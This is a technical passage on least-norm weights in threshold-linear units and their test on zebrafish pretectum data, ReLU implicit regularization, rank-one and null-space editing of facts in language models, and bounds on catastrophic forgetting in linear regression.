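In the two-input example, $w_1$ is negative everywhere on the ray, so the model requires an inhibitory synapse from the first input, whatever the norm of the weights. The second weight, $1 - s$, is positive at the least-norm solution but reaches zero at $(-2, 0)$, which has a norm of 2. Every solution with a norm below 2 therefore has an excitatory synapse from the second input. Biswas and colleagues call this limit the critical norm of the synapse.

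To find the critical norm of any synapse, we add the constraint that its weight is zero and solve for the least norm again. The solutions below a given norm form a convex set, so if the weight is positive in one and negative in another, it must be zero in some solution between them. The sign therefore can't change as long as the norm limit is below the smallest norm that allows a zero weight. For the second synapse, adding $w_2 = 0$ leaves $(-2, 0)$ as the only solution, and its norm is 2. For the first, $w_1 = 0$ would require $w_2 = 2$, which would make the unit respond to the silent pattern, so no solution exists and the critical norm is infinite.

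The same method predicts whether the unit responds to a new input $x$. The response depends on the sign of the drive $w \cdot x$, so the critical norm for $x$ is the least norm under the extra constraint $w \cdot x = 0$. Below that norm, either all solutions make the unit respond to $x$ or none do. Predicting the sign of a synapse is the special case in which only one input is active.

| New input | Drive at $(-1, 1)$ | Prediction | Critical norm |
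|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $-1$ | silent | infinite |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | responds | 2 |
| $(1, 2)$ | 1 | responds | 1.49 |
| $(-0.3, 0.4)$ | 0.7 | responds | 10 |

The least-norm solution has a norm of 1.41, so the prediction for $(1, 2)$ fails as soon as the weights are about 5% longer than necessary. The prediction for $(-0.3, 0.4)$ is much safer, although its drive is smaller. As long as the same inequalities bind, the critical norm satisfies

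$$W_{\text{cr}}^2 = \|w_*\|^2 + \frac{(w_* \cdot x)^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2},$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of the new input at right angles to all the active and binding patterns. For $(-0.3, 0.4)$ this part is tiny, because the input points almost the same way as the active pattern $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The known responses then nearly determine the new one. A large drive is less reassuring if most of the new input lies in directions about which the data say nothing.

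We usually don't know the true limit on a neuron's weights, but we can still rank predictions by critical norm and expect the top-ranked ones to be right most often.

### A test in zebrafish

Biswas and colleagues tested this on recordings from the zebrafish pretectum, a brain area that receives signals from the retina and helps keep the eyes and body steady when the surroundings seem to move. The recordings came from two earlier experiments with larval fish. In Svara and colleagues' experiment, moving gratings made the fish turn their eyes (the optokinetic response). In Naumann and colleagues' experiment, gratings moving below the fish made them swim to hold their position (the optomotor response). Each experiment had eight stimuli, four with motion on one side only and four with motion on both.

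Each unit in the model was a population of cells that responded to the same stimuli. The optokinetic data had 11 such response types, based on 97 cells, and the optomotor data had 16, which formed eight mirror-image pairs.

These populations may all connect to one another, but at a steady state each can be treated as a separate threshold-linear unit. Its activity then depends only on its own incoming weights and on the activity of its inputs, most of which the experimenters had recorded. Each unit had 15 inputs in the optokinetic model (the ten other populations, four signals from the retina and a constant) and 18 in the optomotor model.

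For each population, Biswas and colleagues set aside each stimulus in turn and found the shortest weights that reproduced the responses to the other seven. They used these weights to predict whether the population would respond to the missing stimulus. Seven constraints on 15 or 18 weights leave many solutions, so the predictions test whether the shortest weights are a good choice.

| | Optokinetic | Optomotor |
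|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 88 | 128 |
| Correct, least-norm weights | 55 | 94 |
| Correct, always predicting silence | 63 | 78 |
| Top predictions correct in every population, ranked by critical norm | 3 | 4 |
| Top predictions correct in every population, ranked by size of drive | 1 | 3 |

On its own, the least-norm solution did poorly on the optokinetic data. It was right 63% of the time, while always predicting silence would have been right 72% of the time. On the optomotor data, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting silence.

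The ranking by critical norm did much better. For each population, Biswas and colleagues ranked the eight predictions from highest to lowest critical norm and counted how many were correct before the first mistake. The first three were correct for all 11 optokinetic populations, and the first four for all 16 optomotor populations. The size of the drive was a less reliable guide, as expected from the formula for the critical norm.

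To judge whether this could be luck, suppose that the least-norm weights gave $T$ correct predictions out of eight for some population, and that the first $E$ in the ranking were all correct. A random order would do at least as well with probability

$$\frac{T}{8} \times \frac{T-1}{7} \times \dots \times \frac{T-E+1}{8-E+1}.$$

With four correct predictions, including the first three in the ranking, this is $\tfrac48 \times \tfrac37 \times \tfrac26$, or 7.1%. That was also the median for the optokinetic populations, which ranged from 1.8% to 21%. The median for the optomotor populations was 3.6%.

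None of these probabilities is very impressive by itself, but it is striking that every population passed. The combined probability would be tiny if the populations were independent. They aren't, because they serve as one another's inputs and many come in mirror-image pairs, so a fairer estimate would have to account for this. Still, the large number of silent responses is unlikely to explain the result. If each guess of silence had an independent 72% chance of being right, 33 in a row would be right about once in 60,000 attempts.

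This evidence supports the claim that the recorded responses, together with some limit on the weights, determine certain other responses. It is weaker evidence that the neurons have least-norm weights, since the least-norm predictions were worse than guessing that the neurons would be silent in one of the two datasets.

Nobody recorded the retinal inputs, so Biswas and colleagues assumed that each was on whenever its stimulus was present, at a strength equal to the average positive response in the pretectum. Changing this strength would change how much weight the retinal synapses need, and so which solution is shortest. The analysis treated the activity measurements as exact, although they came from calcium fluorescence, a slow and indirect signal. The test covered only whether a population responded, not how strongly.

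Leaving out connections from a population to itself turns out to be harmless. The test had to exclude them, because the missing response would otherwise have been one of the inputs used to predict it. If such a connection exists with weight $u < 1$, the population needs only $1 - u$ times as much input from elsewhere, so a norm of $W$ becomes

$$\sqrt{(1-u)^2 W^2 + u^2}.$$

The best choice of $u$ gives a squared norm of $W^2/(1 + W^2)$. This always increases with $W$, so the ranking stays the same.

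The theory was originally meant to predict synapses, but nobody has tested those predictions in the pretectum yet. The optokinetic recordings come with electron-microscope images of the same tissue, which could show whether synapses with high critical norms exist. Biswas and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Does gradient descent still find the shortest weights?

For a linear unit, gradient descent from zero reaches the least-norm solution because its steps are sums of patterns and the row space contains only one exact solution. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, show that this argument still holds if the unit's output is a strictly increasing function of its drive, because a required response then still determines the drive exactly. One example is the leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative drive instead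 of blocking it.

The second half of the argument fails for an ordinary ReLU. The steps are still sums of patterns, but the row space can now contain many exact solutions. In the two-input example, the patterns span the whole plane, so the entire ray of solutions lies in the row space.

In that example, gradient descent with tiny steps does end at the least-norm solution, $(-1, 1)$. The first step increases the response to the active pattern and gives the silent one a negative drive. From then on the silent pattern has no effect, because the slope of a ReLU is zero when its drive is negative. (We have to treat the slope as positive at exactly zero drive, or training would never start. PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets it to zero, so a ReLU with all its weights at zero would learn nothing.)

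Vardi and Shamir found a case with three patterns in which gradient descent misses the least-norm solution. The patterns and required responses are

$$(3, -1, 0) \to 16, \qquad (4, 2, 0) \to 18, \qquad (0, \gamma, \gamma) \to 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. The two active patterns fix the first two weights at 5 and $-1$. The silent one requires only that the third weight be at most 1, so the shortest solution is $(5, -1, 0)$.

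Starting from zero, the second weight at first rises, although it must end at $-1$. This gives the silent pattern a positive drive, so gradient descent pushes the third weight below zero. When the second weight later falls, the silent pattern switches off and the third weight stops changing. With tiny steps, the third weight ends at about $-0.04$ for $\gamma = 1$, $-0.11$ for $\gamma = 2$ and $-0.21$ for $\gamma = 5$.

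Even with $\gamma = 5$, the weights are less than 0.1% longer than necessary. But this small error rules out the kind of exact description that works for linear units. The set of exact solutions is the same for every positive $\gamma$, while gradient descent ends at a different point in it for each $\gamma$. No function of the weights alone can have its only minimum at all of those points. Vardi and Shamir prove the stronger result that any function which gradient descent always minimises must take the same value for all nonzero weights, so minimising it does not favour any of these weights over others.

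If gradient descent with tiny steps starts at zero and reaches an exact fit, its weights are still at most twice as long as the shortest exact solution, $v$. During learning, a pattern with a negative drive has no effect on the weights. Otherwise, a pattern that requires a positive response moves the drive towards its value under $v$. A pattern that requires silence lowers the drive, also towards its value under $v$, which is zero or less. So the distance from the weights to $v$ never grows. That distance starts at $\|v\|$, so the final weights have a length of at most $2\|v\|$.

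The condition that training reaches an exact fit matters more than it did for linear units, because training can now stop before reaching one. Suppose training in the two-input example starts at $(1, -1)$. The pattern that should produce a response of 1 has a drive of $-1$, where the slope of the unit's response is zero, so this pattern does not change the weights. The pattern that should produce silence has a drive of 0.2, which training reduces to zero. The weights converge to $(0.84, -1.12)$, where the unit's response to both patterns is 0.

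### High-dimensional data

Random patterns with very many inputs are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere with each other much less than Vardi and Shamir's patterns do. Lai and colleagues used this to work out where gradient descent with finite steps ends on such data. Their targets can be positive or negative. A single ReLU can't produce a negative output, so the best it can do for a negative target is output zero.

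They assume that the starting weights are small and give every pattern a slightly positive drive. With high probability, patterns with positive targets then stay active throughout training, while those with negative targets become silent after one step and stay silent. From then on, the unit acts as a linear unit trained only on the positive examples, and it ends at the fit to those examples nearest to its weights after the first step.

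The least-norm solution is also a linear fit to a subset of the examples, as we saw with binding inequalities. But Lai and colleagues point out that this subset has no explicit formula. It always includes the positive examples and may include some negative ones, fitted to a response of zero, depending on how the patterns overlap. Gradient descent here sorts the examples by the sign of their targets, regardless of which subset gives the least norm.

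The two solutions are therefore close but not identical. If $P_-$ is the number of negative examples and $V$ is the total variance of the inputs, the distance between them is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_-}{V}},$$

up to constants that depend on the sizes of the targets. If all the targets are positive, the distance is zero.

Two perpendicular patterns of length 1 show where the gap comes from. Suppose their targets are 1 and $-1$, and the learning rate is 0.5. From a tiny positive start, the first step adds about half of the positive pattern and subtracts about half of the negative one. The unit is now silent on the negative pattern, so the subtracted half stays in the weights. Training ends at the positive pattern minus half of the negative one, while the shortest solution is the positive pattern alone. A learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the gap from about 0.5 to 0.1. If the second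 target were 0 instead of $-1$, there would be almost no overshoot.

Adding inputs brings the two solutions closer together, but with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the gap between them can remain a fixed fraction of the least-norm solution's length. Each pattern in this regime has a squared length of about $V$, so for targets of size 1 the least-norm solution has a length of about $\sqrt{P_+/V}$, where $P_+$ is the number of positive examples. This length shrinks at the same rate as the gap when inputs are added. Both solutions give the same responses to the training patterns, but their responses to new patterns may differ.

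The theorem also requires many inputs. If they all have the same variance, their number must exceed the square of the number of patterns by a constant factor, so 100 patterns need more than 10,000 inputs. The starting condition is restrictive too, because with random starting weights some positive examples would begin with a negative drive. In the simulations by Lai and colleagues, the unit stayed silent on these examples.

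The model can also fit negative targets if it subtracts the output of a second ReLU. Lai and colleagues prove that one unit then ends up as a linear fit to the positive examples and the other as a linear fit to the negative ones. The gap between each fit and the least-norm solution is of the same order as before.

### Networks of threshold-linear units

The usual remedy for bad starting weights is to use more units. A shallow ReLU network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and its output is a weighted sum of their activities, with adjustable weights. A training example that leaves one hidden unit silent may activate another.

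Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that, for high-dimensional data with weak correlations, a number of hidden units proportional to $\log P$ is enough for training to reach an exact fit with high probability. The reason is easiest to see for perpendicular patterns. With random starting weights, a hidden unit has a one-half chance of being active for a given pattern and the same chance of having an output weight with the right sign. The chance that none of $m$ units meets both conditions is therefore $(\tfrac34)^m$. With 1,000 patterns and 40 hidden units, the chance that any pattern is left out is at most about 1%.

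Fitting the data is easier than fitting it with the shortest weights. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, showed that for perpendicular patterns and very small starting weights, training can reach a network with the smallest possible norm. That network amounts to two hidden units, one computing the least-norm linear fit to the examples with positive targets and the other computing the same for those with negative targets. But the proof requires one hidden unit that starts out active for every positive example, and another that starts out active for every negative one. With random starting weights, the number of units needed to meet this condition grows roughly like $2^P$, or about a million for 20 patterns.

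Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out how networks between these two sizes learn. As the starting weights become very small, training becomes a series of long pauses, each followed by a sudden drop in the loss. During a pause, every hidden unit that hasn't finished learning is still close to zero. These units grow exponentially, each at a rate that depends on the unfitted examples for which it is active and has the right sign. When one becomes large enough to affect the output noticeably, it quickly fits all of those examples and stops growing. The remaining units then turn towards the examples that are still unfitted.

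Town and colleagues give an algorithm that predicts the order and timing of these events from the data and the starting weights, without training the network. In a training run with six hidden units and 64 perpendicular patterns, the loss dropped at the predicted times. The examples a unit fits therefore depend on the targets, its random starting weights, and the examples other units have already fitted.

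Sharing the work in this way makes the weights longer. Suppose that a hidden unit fits $k$ perpendicular patterns of length 1, all with a target of 1. Training keeps its input and output weights equally long, and half of their total squared length comes to $\sqrt{k}$. One unit that fits all $P$ patterns therefore costs $\sqrt{P}$. If each new unit instead fits half of the patterns that remain, the total is

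$$\sqrt{\frac P2} + \sqrt{\frac P4} + \sqrt{\frac P8} + \dots \approx 2.41\sqrt{P}.$$

The network needs more units, but each one handles fewer examples than the last, so the total squared norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum. Town and colleagues prove a similar bound for training from random initial weights. If all the targets have the same size and there are many examples of each sign, the squared norm is, with high probability, at most five times the smallest possible. The bound covers networks far too small to reach the minimum. Town and colleagues attribute this limit to a 2025 result by Boursier and others, which shows that training almost always misses the minimum with fewer than about $2^P$ hidden units. The bound is the same for all the network sizes it covers, so it does not show how quickly the norm falls towards the minimum as the network grows.

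## How can one new association be added to weights that already store many?

Suppose the unit in the running example has finished training, with weights $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$, and must now learn a third association, in which the pattern $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ produces a response of 0. The pattern currently produces 0.2. We could retrain on all three patterns, but that takes time and requires the first two, which we may no longer have. Two rules correct the response in one step.

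### Two exact updates

Let $k$ be the new pattern and $e$ the error, the required response minus the current one. Here $e = -0.2$. Any change $\Delta$ to the weights that fits the new pattern must satisfy $k \cdot \Delta = e$. The smallest such change is the Kaczmarz update from earlier:

$$\Delta = \frac{e}{\|k\|^2}\,k = (0, -0.12, -0.16).$$

The response to the new pattern is now 0, but the second old pattern overlaps the new one by 0.36, so the response to it falls by $0.2 \times 0.36$, from 1 to about 0.93. The first old pattern doesn't overlap the new one, so the response to it doesn't change.

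The other rule looks for the smallest change that also preserves the old responses, which adds the constraint $X\Delta = 0$. The change must then lie in the null space. Let $P = I - X^+X$, the matrix that keeps only the null-space part of a vector. Since $\Delta = P\Delta$ and $P$ is symmetric, $k \cdot \Delta = (Pk)\cdot\Delta$. We again have a single constraint, with $Pk$ in place of $k$, so

$$\Delta = \frac{e}{\|Pk\|^2}\,Pk.$$

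In the example, the part of the new pattern orthogonal to the old ones is $Pk = (0, 0, 0.8)$, and the weights change by $(0, 0, -0.25)$. All three responses are now exact. The change has length 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the first rule.

If the old weights were the least-norm solution for the old patterns, the second rule gives the least-norm solution for the enlarged set. $Pk$ is the new pattern minus a combination of old ones, so the new weights are still a sum of patterns. We can therefore build the least-norm solution one association at a time, provided we also update the projection:

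$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{(Pk)(Pk)^T}{\|Pk\|^2}.$$

Tapson and van Schaik's recursion approaches this one as its starting matrix grows. Neither recursion needs the old patterns, but both need a matrix with $N^2$ entries, which is a million for a unit with 1,000 weights.

The second rule requires a large weight change when little of the new pattern is orthogonal to the old ones. For example, if the new pattern were $(0, 0.6, 0.08)$, the third weight would have to change by $-2.5$. If the new pattern lies entirely in the row space, the old responses determine its response, so no weight change can correct it without changing them too. The example reaches this point after its third association, because three independent patterns span a three-dimensional space.

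### When no direction is free

Suppose that the unit had already stored a faint third pattern, $(0, 0, 0.1)$, with a required response of 0. The weights $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$ fit it too, but now there is no null space, and fitting $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ must disturb something. The best we can do is to keep the total squared change in the old responses small. That total is

$$\|X\Delta\|^2 = \Delta^T S \Delta, \qquad S = X^TX,$$

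where $S$ is the input covariance before averaging. Minimising it subject to $k \cdot \Delta = e$ is the least-norm problem with a general quadratic cost, so the earlier formula applies with $S$ as the cost matrix:

$$\Delta = \frac{e}{k^T S^{-1} k}\,S^{-1}k.$$

In the example this gives $(0.002, -0.008, -0.244)$, nearly the same as the null-space rule gave without the faint pattern.

| Change | Old responses (should be 1, 1, 0) | Total squared change |
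|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 1, 0.928, −0.016 | 0.0054 |
| Smallest change measured by $S$ | 1.002, 0.997, −0.024 | 0.0006 |

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ turns the new pattern towards directions in which the old patterns have only small components. Here, a large change to the third weight barely alters the unit's outputs for the stored patterns, because the third input was close to zero in all of them.

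### Rewriting one layer of a network

Bau, Liu and colleagues used this rule to edit image-generating networks in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). They treated one layer as a memory like Kohonen's. Its input is a key $k$, its output is a value $v = Wk$, and each row of the weight matrix $W$ is one linear unit. The key describes what is at one location in an image, and the value determines the shapes drawn there. Similar keys occur at similar places in many images, so changing the value for one key changes a whole class of images. A user could paste a hat onto one horse, mark a few other horses' heads to show how far the change should extend, and get a generator that put hats on horses in general.

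To derive the edit, collect the old keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. The key covariance is $S = KK^T$. (The editing literature writes $C$ for this matrix, but it is the one that compares input channels, not the correlation matrix of this article.) Suppose the original weights $W_0$ minimise the squared error on the old pairs, so that $W_0S = VK^T$. We want new weights $W_1$ that minimise the same error but give exactly $v_*$ for the new key $k_*$. With one Lagrange multiplier per output, collected in a vector $\Lambda$, the condition for the minimum is

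$$W_1S = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the first equation and multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(S^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

Every row changes along the same direction, $S^{-1}k_*$, so the change is a matrix of rank one. The new value affects only how far each row moves. Requiring $W_1k_* = v_*$ fixes those distances:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^TS^{-1}k_*}.$$

Each row therefore follows the covariance rule above, with its own error, so no other edit that stores the new value is shorter, with length measured by $S$. The edit changes the layer's outputs on the old keys as little as possible even if $W_0$ is not a least-squares fit, and the weights of a trained network need not be one. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove this for several new keys at once. They also show that giving errors in some outputs more weight than others does not change the edit,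 so the edit depends on the old data only through the covariance of the keys.

Bau and colleagues could not use the formula for $\Lambda$ directly, because a layer in an image generator also contains nonlinear steps. They kept the direction $S^{-1}k_*$ and used optimisation to find the best distances along it. Restricting the change to one layer and one direction was important, because when they let all the weights vary, the network fitted the user's example without learning a general rule.

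### Editing facts in a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the same algebra to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can change a model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. This requires a layer to edit, a key for the Space Needle and a value that leads to "Paris".

Meng et al. ran experiments to choose the layer that ROME edits. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at this position came from the feed-forward layers, which process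 each token separately. Each of these layers has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second as the memory.

The key is the input to that matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. The value is an output, found by search, that makes the model complete the sentence with the new answer. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a". The covariance comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula then inserts the fact in one step.

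In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence for ROME. Meng and colleagues gave more importance to a test on counterfactual statements, in which ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without affecting other subjects. Rival methods achieved only one of these two results.

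A rank-one edit can work even if the layer did not store the fact before the edit. The formula guarantees the new output for almost any key and layer, just as we can make a linear unit give any response to a new pattern. The edits show that a layer can serve as a memory, but the evidence that it already does comes from the restoration experiment.

### Projecting edits onto the null space

Keeping a model up to date takes more than one edit. MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, stores many facts at once by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on new and old keys, which can leave some error in both. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead projects each edit onto the null space of the preserved keys, so that in theory the edit doesn't change anything the model already knew.

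They estimated those keys from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. The null space of $K$ is the same as that of $S$, which is far smaller than $K$, so they could find it from the eigenvectors of $S$. AlphaEdit also adds a penalty on the size of the change. For a first edit, each row with error $e$ changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{e}{1 + \|Pk_*\|^2}\,Pk_*.$$

This update has the same direction as the null-space rule's but is too small to fit the new association exactly. In the running example, the third weight changes by $-0.098$ instead of $-0.25$, and the new response falls only from 0.2 to 0.12. The fit is closer for larger keys. For later edits, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the outputs for facts it has already edited.

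Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to LLaMA3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two standard sets of facts.

| Method | CounterFact: edits that worked | zsRE: edits that worked | CounterFact: unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 64.4% | 2.0% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 34.6% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.5% | 67.9% |

ROME had been almost perfect on zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL, but here nearly all its edits were lost. AlphaEdit did much better, but it still scored below the unedited model's 89.5% on the unrelated facts, so the projection had not protected everything.

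### The null space is only approximate

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *BetaEdit* that the key covariance of a real model usually has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats every eigenvalue below a small threshold, about 0.01 or 0.02, as zero. Because these eigenvalues are not exactly zero, any edit along those directions slightly changes the old outputs.

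In the example with the faint pattern, the eigenvalues of $S$ are 1.8, 0.2 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, the third direction counts as free, so the null-space rule again changes the third weight by $-0.25$. This moves the response to the faint pattern from 0 to $-0.025$. One such error hardly matters, but a real layer has many weak directions and receives thousands of edits. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit disturbed the old outputs more and more over the course of 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, and often more than MEMIT, which uses no projection.

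Edits also interfere with one another. The recursive rule at the start of this section updates $P$ after each association so the next one cannot disturb it. An editor that omits this step protects the original keys but not the facts it has just written. In one of BetaEdit's tests, after 2,000 edits computed without accounting for earlier ones, LLaMA3 gave none of the new answers, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped to 10%. When the method included the keys of earlier edits in the covariance, 95.6% of the edits worked and the MMLU score was 59.8%.

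Protecting the edits also helps protect everything else the weights store, because it makes the total change to the weights smaller. Liu and colleagues prove that the change is smaller as long as the edits don't conflict with each other. Without this protection, edits with overlapping keys keep adding to the same directions. The paper also tests making every edit smaller and protecting random keys instead of the edited ones. Both slowed the growth of the weight change, but fewer edits worked.

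BetaEdit, their own method, restores the penalty for disturbing old outputs to AlphaEdit's objective and recomputes the approximate null space every 1,000 edits so that it also excludes the edited keys. The table gives the share of CounterFact edits that succeeded when the editor inserted one fact at a time. All three methods here account for earlier edits.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
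|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit ruined LLaMA3 between 300 and 5,000 edits, but GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, still worked after 10,000. The choice of model clearly matters, and the theory doesn't explain why. BetaEdit needed both of its additions on LLaMA3. With either one missing, none of the edits worked after 5,000 had been made.

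*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projection after every batch of edits by subtracting the directions that the new keys occupy. For a single key, this is the recursion for $P$ given earlier, except that a threshold ignores very small components. This update avoids recomputing the eigenvectors of a large matrix, and the whole procedure ran 1.6 to 3.5 times as fast as AlphaEdit. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit.

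With 10,000 edits in batches of 100, 98.3% of EvoEdit's edits worked, compared with 66.8% of AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit's zero in the table above comes from a harder test, in which the editor made one edit at a time and an edit counted only if the new answer was the model's most likely output. In EvoEdit's comparison, 94.0% of the edits made by plain fine-tuning worked, but it preserved only 38% of unrelated facts, while EvoEdit preserved 64%.

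No updating scheme can increase the number of free directions. If a method preserves an edit exactly, that edit uses up one of them, and edits with similar keys need the same one. Liu and colleagues saw this when they used the last token of the prompt as the key instead of the last token of the subject. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so the keys were similar. After 300 edits to LLaMA3, only 54.7% worked, and after 2,000, none did. Several edits to one subject would cause the same problem, which the standard tests avoid by giving each edit a different subject.

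### Which old keys?

Every method so far protects the keys in some sample of text, usually Wikipedia. If an edit changes one row by $\Delta$, the damage on other text is $\Delta^TS'\Delta$, where $S'$ is the key covariance for that text. The edit puts most of its change in directions that are weak in Wikipedia, but these may be strong in other text. In the example with the faint pattern, the covariance rule changed the third weight by $-0.244$ because the third input never exceeded 0.1. On a pattern such as $(0, 0, 1)$, that edit would change the response by $-0.244$, ten times as much as on the faint pattern.

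Kwon and colleagues found such damage in mathematics and programming. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to the model OLMo-2, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model solved 35.2% of the problems when the covariance came from Wikipedia, and 48.5% when it came from the mixture of text on which OLMo-2 had originally trained. The same change in covariance raised its score on a programming test from 14.0% to 23.8%, but made the edits slightly less effective.

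For most models the original training text is not public, and later training stages change the keys anyway. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the model generate the text, starting each passage from one random token because the usual opening marker produced too many passages in the style of a helpful assistant. This takes about two hours per model, and the generated text often worked better than the original training text. The largest difference came after a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B. With the same editing formula, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K using the covariance from its own text and 10.9% using the one from Wikipedia.

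### Learning whole tasks in sequence

Ordinary training on one task after another does not store old keys. It often leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. For linear units, we can calculate how severe this forgetting is.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, let each task $m$ have its own patterns $X_m$ and required responses $y_m$, with fewer independent patterns than weights. The unit trains on one task until it fits exactly, then moves to the next. Since gradient descent ends at the exact solution nearest to its start, each task changes the weights by

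$$w \leftarrow w + X_m^+(y_m - X_mw).$$

This is the first update rule of this section, applied to several patterns at once. Geometrically, it projects the weights onto the set of solutions for the current task. Suppose some weights $w_{\text{all}}$ solve every task, and let $P_m$ be the projection onto the null space of $X_m$. Then

$$w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{all}} = P_m(w - w_{\text{all}}).$$

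A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never get farther from $w_{\text{all}}$. The unit can still forget, where forgetting is the average squared error of the final weights on all the tasks seen so far.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has correct weights $(0, 1)$ and learns 91 tasks of one pattern each. The patterns have length 1 and turn in steps of one degree from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Each projection turns the error in the weights by one degree and shortens it by only 0.015%. After the last task the weights are $(0.986, 1)$, and the response to the first pattern is 0.986 when it should be 0. The average squared error over all the tasks is about 0.49. A longer sequence with smaller steps would not help, because it would bring this average closer to 0.5. Evron and colleagues prove that some sequences are even worse, with the largest possible forgetting.

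Presenting the same 91 tasks in random order would cause almost no forgetting, because successive patterns would usually differ by tens of degrees and each projection would remove much of the error.

Repetition helps as well. Suppose two tasks alternate, each with one pattern of length 1, and the patterns overlap by $c$. Starting from zero, after $k$ rounds of training the squared error on the task that the unit did not just practise is at most

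$$c^{2(k-1)}(1 - c^2)\,\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2.$$

After two rounds, the error is largest when the tasks are at an angle of 45 degrees, where it can reach 0.25 if $w_{\text{all}}$ has length 1, because nearly identical tasks barely conflict and perpendicular ones don't interact. After 100 rounds, the worst angle is about 6 degrees, and the error is at most 0.004. Very similar tasks do the most harm in the long run because each projection corrects little. The weights can therefore still be far from $w_{\text{all}}$ when forgetting is already small. With an overlap of 0.999, the weights can still be at 91% of their initial distance from $w_{\text{all}}$ after 100 rounds, although the squared error is below 0.002.

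### How fast does forgetting fade?

Evron and colleagues turned this observation into bounds that hold for any data, provided that one weight vector of length at most 1 solves all the tasks and no $X_m$ lengthens a vector. If $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle for $k$ rounds of training in total, forgetting is at most about

$$T^2 \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\ \frac{N}{k}\right),$$

and for three or more tasks it can be as large as about $T^2/k$. If each task is a random choice from the collection, the expected forgetting is at most about $N/k$, whatever the number of tasks. But $N$ is the number of weights, so for a very large model this guarantee means little until training has gone through an enormous number of tasks.

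We can expect a bound without $N$ because each projection moves the weights at right angles to the remaining error. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to $w_{\text{all}}$ therefore falls by the squared length of the step. Starting from zero, these squared lengths sum to at most $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$, so their average over $k$ tasks is at most $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2/k$. When the tasks come in random order, the length of the next step measures how badly the current weights fit a typical task, so that misfit, averaged over training, must shrink like $1/k$.

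However, this does not bound the misfit of the final weights, which could be worse than the average. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that fitting a task to convergence is the same as taking a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solutions. The gradient of that loss is the displacement from the nearest solution, so a step with learning rate 1 lands exactly on that solution. Most existing theory covered smaller learning rates. By analysing a learning rate of 1, the paper obtained the first bound on the final weights' misfit that does not depend on $N$. This bound falls as $k^{-1/4}$. The paper also proved that forgetting fades in a long enough random sequence even if no task repeats.

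Attia and colleagues improved the rate to $k^{-1/2}$ in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025). Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, reached $k^{-3/4}$ and showed that their method could go only slightly further. Later the same year they found a proof of the full $1/k$ rate. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then gave a simpler proof. For training from zero, it bounds the expected forgetting, counted as half the squared error, by

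$$\frac{10\,R^2\,\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}{k},$$
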